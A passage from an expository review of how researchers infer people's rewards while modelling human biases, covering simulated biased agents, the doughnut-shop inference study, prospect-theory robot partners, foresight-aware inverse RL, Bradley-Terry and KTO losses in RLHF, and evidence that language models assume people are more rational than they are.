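In most of these tests, each person had one bias, sometimes with added noise. Combined biases can hide each other. Suppose the person who believes that a move with an 80 percent chance of success works 94 percent of the time also counts losses four times as heavily as gains. They accept such a move if the possible gain is more than a quarter of the possible loss, as an unbiased person would. If moves work only 60 percent of the time, they require a gain of at least 1.78 times the loss, compared with 0.67 times for an unbiased person. An observer who had watched only the safer moves would not have detected either bias.

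Simulations also contain only biases that researchers have thought of and can write as a formula. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models another such bias, imperfect memory, but concedes that its model is probably too simple for realistic people. Schwarzer and colleagues' network does not need a formula, but its guarantee holds only if the people it observes behave like those in its training data. Covering an unknown human bias would require training data from real people with known rewards, which brings back the problem that simulations were meant to avoid.

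The simulated people also kept the same bias throughout, while real people's planning seems to change with the situation. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, predicted people's actions better by letting planning depth vary from moment to moment.

Finally, in a simulation, the researchers define what counts as a mistake. Chan and colleagues note that their loss-averse person behaves exactly like a rational person whose rewards are f(r) instead of r. An observer who infers f(r) is wrong only because the researchers chose r as the true reward. Nobody has chosen a true reward for real people who turn down the $100 gamble, so the same inference about them may not be a mistake.

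## Reward inference from the behaviour of real people

With real people, researchers have to check an inferred reward function against a substitute for the true one. They have mainly used four.

| Substitute | An inferred reward function passes if | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Later behaviour | It helps to predict what the person does next | A wrong reward function and a wrong human model can predict well together |
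| Other people's judgments | Observers reach the same conclusion about the person | The observers may share a mistaken assumption |
| An assigned goal | It matches the goal that the researchers set | People may also want things that nobody assigned, such as finishing early |
| Help from a machine | People do better with a machine that relies on it | The machine may only need to predict the person's next action |

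*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates the first problem with someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. An observer who infers a strong liking for cigarettes will predict tomorrow's behaviour correctly and still be wrong about what the smoker values. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the goal. Hong and colleagues could measure errors with real Lunar Lander players because they had placed the landing pad themselves. But researchers can only assign simple goals, and the hard cases for an assistant involve things people already want.

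### Explaining a stop at the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues used other people's judgments. Their test case was a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A character takes the shortest route to the cafe, but turns off on the way and eats at the second doughnut shop. If she had wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the first branch, which was closer, and if she had wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. An observer who assumes noisy rationality has to attribute the route to chance.

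The researchers' model of the walker adds two biases to the softmax rule. She may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed shop is open, and she may discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and a second one step later, so she can be tempted by a meal and then regret it.

For example, let k be 1. A doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, for a total of 2, while the cafe meal is worth 2 and then 6, for a total of 8. When the doughnut shop is five steps away and the cafe is eight, the walker values them at

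10/6 − 8/7 = 0.52 for the doughnut, and 2/9 + 6/10 = 0.82 for the meal

so she sets off for the cafe. At the door of the doughnut shop, the values are

10/1 − 8/2 = 6 for the doughnut, and 2/4 + 6/5 = 1.7 for the meal

and she goes in. An observer with this model can infer that she prefers the cafe overall, though not by enough to resist. Evans and colleagues used Bayes' rule to infer the walker's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together.

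Three experiments then compared the model's conclusions with people's. In the first, 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen her choose the cafe twice before. They rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation of her route. For a walker who took a detour around the doughnut shop, they preferred the explanation that she was avoiding temptation.

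In the second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without background information. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model rated highest. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation for both people and the model. Temptation fits the routes only if the values lie in a narrow range.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once, after a detour, then judged which the walker preferred. The model gave a 59 percent probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of participants agreed. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points for the 54 percent, but with 50 people a 95 percent interval should extend about 14 points either way, so the result is compatible with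 an even split. It does suggest that people do not simply take the most frequent choice as the preferred one.

Real people made these judgments, but the walker was fictional and had no preferences to recover. The researchers assumed the form of the biases, inferred their strength, and did not test the model outside the restaurant map. They recognised that human judgments were a weak standard, and named finding an alternative as a priority for further work.

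### Robots that expect people to avoid risk

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) compared prospect theory with noisy rationality as a robot's model of its human partner. They tested each model by how well the robot helped the partner when using it.

In their first study, 30 Mechanical Turk workers imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. The researchers varied the chance of a red light (5 or 95 percent), how they described it and how long participants had to decide. Most participants stopped in every condition, even when the chance was 5 percent and accelerating had the higher expected reward. When the expected rewards differed greatly, participants chose the better action 93 percent of the time.

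In the second study, 50 people chose which tower of cups to build with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood but collapsed 80 percent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most people chose the stable tower. The noisily rational model never assigns the worse option a probability above one half, so its closest possible prediction is an even split.

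The researchers scored each model by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choice rates. Lower is better.

| Study | Noisy rationality | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light, 30 people | −3.3 | −5.7 |
| Cup towers, 50 people online | −1.3 | −8.7 |

These scores measure fit, because Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same choice rates they had fitted them to. The tower study had only one choice rate, and prospect theory had six adjustable parameters to match it with. The significance tests also provide little evidence of how well either model would predict new people, because their degrees of freedom correspond to 30 samples of the fitted parameters, not to the 50 participants.

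With its 1992 median parameters, prospect theory would have wrongly predicted that participants would choose the unstable tower. Those parameters give a 20 percent chance a weight of 0.26, which makes the unstable tower worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. With the exponent of 0.67 from Imai and colleagues' meta-analysis, the values are 5.9 and 7.4, so the theory correctly predicts the stable tower. What participants had seen may also explain their choice. They had watched videos in which one of five unstable towers stood, and Erev and colleagues found that people who see results move towards the option that pays more on most trials, which here is the stable tower.

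In the final study, ten members of Stanford University built towers with a real robot arm. After ten practice rounds, each person built one tower with each version of the robot. They built the stable tower in 75 percent of trials. The noisily rational robot predicted that they would build the unstable one, so it often reached for the cup its partner wanted. People finished faster with the prospect-theory robot, and its arm travelled a shorter distance, though the difference in distance was just short of significance at the usual two-sided threshold.

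Avoiding the wrong prediction clearly helped, but a robot that assumed everyone wanted the stable tower would probably have done as well. The robot also had to know the points and probabilities in advance, so it predicted choices from known rewards rather than inferring what people wanted. Kwon and colleagues fitted the parameters separately for driving and for stacking cups, and did not test whether a model of someone's driving would predict how that person builds towers.

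### Inferring attention and foresight

Two recent studies use richer models of how people plan. The attention-aware inverse planning of Banerjee and colleagues, from October 2025, assumes that drivers plan with a simplified picture of the road. Each possible picture C includes some objects and leaves out others, and a driver uses it with probability

P(C) ∝ exp(expected reward from planning with C − number of objects in C + bias)

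Suppose noticing an ice patch would raise a driver's expected reward from 85 to 95. After subtracting 1 for the extra object, noticing the ice is better by 9, so an unbiased driver almost always notices it. With a bias of −10 against noticing ice, noticing it is worse by 1, and the driver does so only 27 percent of the time. The observer looks for the bias that makes the driver's route most probable, averaging over the mental pictures of the road the driver might have had.

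The method assumes the reward function and how attention works, and learns the strength of each bias. Even in the traffic scenes recorded on real roads, software drove the car whose biases the researchers estimated, and only the surrounding traffic followed human drivers. The method therefore still has to be tested on people, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related approach that assumes acquiring information takes mental effort, and estimates both this effort and the rewards from the same choices.

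Kim and colleagues' November 2026 study of foresight used the behaviour of 52 people who steered a simulated pedestrian across a road and 47 people who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The researchers assumed that a person has one reward function but may look further ahead at some moments than at others. On the highway, they allowed four lookahead times, ranging from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

Their method first learns the reward function and a separate policy for each distance. It does this adversarially: the reward function learns to score people's actions above the policies' actions, while the policies learn to earn more reward. A second network, called a router, then learns how to mix the policies in each state:

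P(a | s) = sum over h of p(h | s)·πₕ(a | s)

Here πₕ is the policy that looks h steps ahead, and p(h | s) is the router's weight on that policy in state s. In the cognitive part of the model, the researchers fix the possible look-ahead distances and learn from the data when each applies.

The test used road layouts and traffic scenarios left out of training. The table shows how often people took the action to which each method assigned the highest probability.

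| Method | Pedestrian | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed distance | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Distance varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Distance varies between states | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Standard IRL, which assumes noisily rational planning with unlimited foresight, was the least accurate. Letting foresight vary by state instead of by episode accounted for about a third of the improvement in the pedestrian task and half in the highway task. Most of the rest came from simply limiting foresight.

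The new method looks worse when measured by negative log-likelihood. It scored 1.58 for pedestrians and 1.51 for drivers, while guessing among the five possible actions would score 1.61. Its probabilities were therefore hardly better than guesses, although its first choice was usually right. Standard IRL scored 15.7 and 4.4 because it made very confident mistakes. Direct imitation, which doesn't infer a reward function, scored 0.95 and 0.62, so it would be a better choice for an observer who only wants to predict behaviour in familiar tasks.

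Inferring rewards should be more useful in a new task, where there is no behaviour to imitate, but Kim and colleagues tested only new episodes of the same two tasks. The better human model also made little difference to the inferred rewards. They correlated at about 0.75 with the rewards from standard IRL in the pedestrian task and 0.86 in the highway task, close to the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. The improvement in prediction therefore came mostly from a better account of how people plan, and is little evidence of which reward function is closer to what they wanted.

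The researchers also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire answers, which provide evidence about the human model from outside the task. People whose foresight varied less reported more anxiety, but the relation was no longer significant after controlling for task scores. More impulsive people shifted their foresight more when near a vehicle on the highway. The corresponding result for pedestrians was not significant, and the highway measure varied considerably between training runs.

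### Preference comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Developers of language models infer rewards from people on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score responses. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

The usual human model for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B as

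P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r is a response's reward. Boltzmann rationality for two options is

P(A) = exp(β·r_A) / (exp(β·r_A) + exp(β·r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β·r_A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B))), which is the Bradley-Terry model when β is 1. In that model, a response with a reward 1 point higher should win 73 percent of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) derives the same formula by assuming that annotators add random noise to each response's value and pick the response with the higher total.

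The reward model cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. To match the first two figures, A's reward would have to be 1.39 points above C's, but to match the third it would have to be 0.69 points below. The model's best fit is to give all three responses the same reward, which predicts a 50 percent split in every comparison.

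Dong and colleagues show that giving a reward model more detailed information about responses can make this problem worse, because it can then distinguish more of the responses that form cycles. An individual's choices can also violate the model. Peterson and colleagues found that the value people place on an amount of money depends on the other options available, and annotators may judge a response differently depending on which response it is paired with.

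According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), identifying groups of annotators with different preferences requires rankings of at least three responses, so comparing pairs is not enough.

### A loss function based on prospect theory

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the Bradley-Terry model with one based on prospect theory. Its method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a good or bad label for each response rather than a comparison between two responses.

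It trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. A response's implied reward r is the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since training began. The reference point z₀ is the average of this quantity over the model's own responses. The value of a response is

λ_D·σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is good, and λ_U·σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is bad

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Training raises the total value by making good responses more probable and bad ones less so. With β and λ_D at 1 and the reference point at 0, doubling the probability of a good response raises its value from 0.50 to 0.67. Doubling it again gives 0.80, and a third doubling gives 0.89. The flattening resembles prospect theory's value curve.

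Ethayarajh and colleagues dropped much of the rest of prospect theory. They removed the weighting function because annotators do not see the model's probabilities, and replaced the 1992 value curve because its exponent made training unstable. The weights λ_D and λ_U balance good examples against bad ones, so a gain and a loss of the same size still count equally for any one response. Developers set these weights to get good results and do not estimate them from annotators' choices. The "gains" are changes in a model's probabilities, which annotators do not experience.

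In language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method based on the Bradley-Terry model, while using up to 90 percent fewer examples of good responses. These tests compared the quality of the trained models' answers, so they show that the loss function works but not that it describes annotators accurately. DPO also fits the paper's definition of a "human-aware" loss. A simple method that scored good responses +1 and bad ones −1 did as well as DPO in every model except the largest, which suggests that success does not depend on the details of prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single loss function is best in every setting.

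*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapted the method to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) used it to make reasoning models more factual. Raheja and Pochhi list it among the main current methods and identify binary feedback as its key property. It seems to have been adopted more for the convenience of simple labels than for the psychology behind it.

### Giving biased answers less weight

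If an observer uses the wrong β for every comparison, the inferred rewards still rank the options correctly, as Skalse and Abate proved. Annotators' biases are harder to deal with because they affect some comparisons more than others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore gave each comparison its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

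D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the annotator's choice. θ sets where β falls as D rises, and k sets how sharply. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a D of 0.2 gives a β of 0.95, and a D of 0.8 gives a β of 0.05. D depends on the annotator's answer as well as the question, so someone who avoids a common fallacy keeps their full influence.

The researchers simulated the annotators using about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases. They paired each question's least biased answer with its most biased one, and by default marked the most biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used its scores to train a language model. The table shows how often the language model gave the less biased answer. It did so 42.4 percent of the time before this training.

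| Biased labels per unbiased label | β fixed at 1 | β set for each response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better, because when three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the other answer, the best-fitting reward favours the biased answer whatever value of β the labels share. The reward model favours the other answer only if the β of the unbiased label is more than three times that of the biased ones. The method therefore allows the estimates of D, which come from a language model used as a judge, to outweigh the majority of labels.

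The method's success depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. For biases on which the judge was right more than 85 percent of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with the fixed β. For four biases, the judge was right less than 55 percent of the time, and accuracy rose by at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct a judge that was consistently wrong about it.

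They did test transfer on a small scale. A model trained on part of another 205-question data set answered 44.3 percent of the main data set's questions about anchoring (relying too much on the first piece of information) without the bias, compared with 37.7 percent for the untrained model. Anchoring was among the biases in the training questions, so this tested transfer to new questions but not to a new bias.

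Real annotators may not show these biases as often or as clearly as the simulated ones. Someone also has to decide which answers are biased, which is easy when the question is about probability but not when a person turns down an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and defend the method by restricting it to situations where psychologists have long found people less rational.

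### What language models expect of people

A language model that judges people's choices, or infers what they want, has its own model of how people decide. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* by asking GPT-4o, Llama 3 and other language models to predict and simulate choices from a large data set of human decisions. The language models' answers were closer to expected value theory than people's choices were. An assistant that assumes people are more rational than they are could misread ordinary caution as a sign of unusual preferences.

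Liu and colleagues also found that models and people draw closely matching inferences from someone else's choices, because people also tend to assume that others are rational. This makes human judgments a weaker substitute for the true reward, since a model can match them by making the same mistake. Evans and colleagues' participants did allow for temptation and false beliefs, but they were judging a walk past a doughnut shop, which is more familiar than a choice between gambles. People may be better judges of biases they recognise from their own lives.

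Evidence on newer models is less direct. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) asked models and people to estimate the expected payoffs of games. Models trained to reason step by step generally matched people's estimates better than other models did. The match also improved as models came closer to the game-theoretic optimum, but only up to a point, after which it weakened. The task concerned how people evaluate games rather than how they play them. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models slightly worse at predicting people's actual responses.

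*AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*, a news story by Priyadarshini, reports a study in which models overestimated how rationally people would play strategic games. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' result, although neither this study nor the one on evaluating games repeated their test. In some of the games where people's estimates varied widely, none of the models reproduced that spread, so even a model that matches the average person may be wrong about the particular person it is helping.
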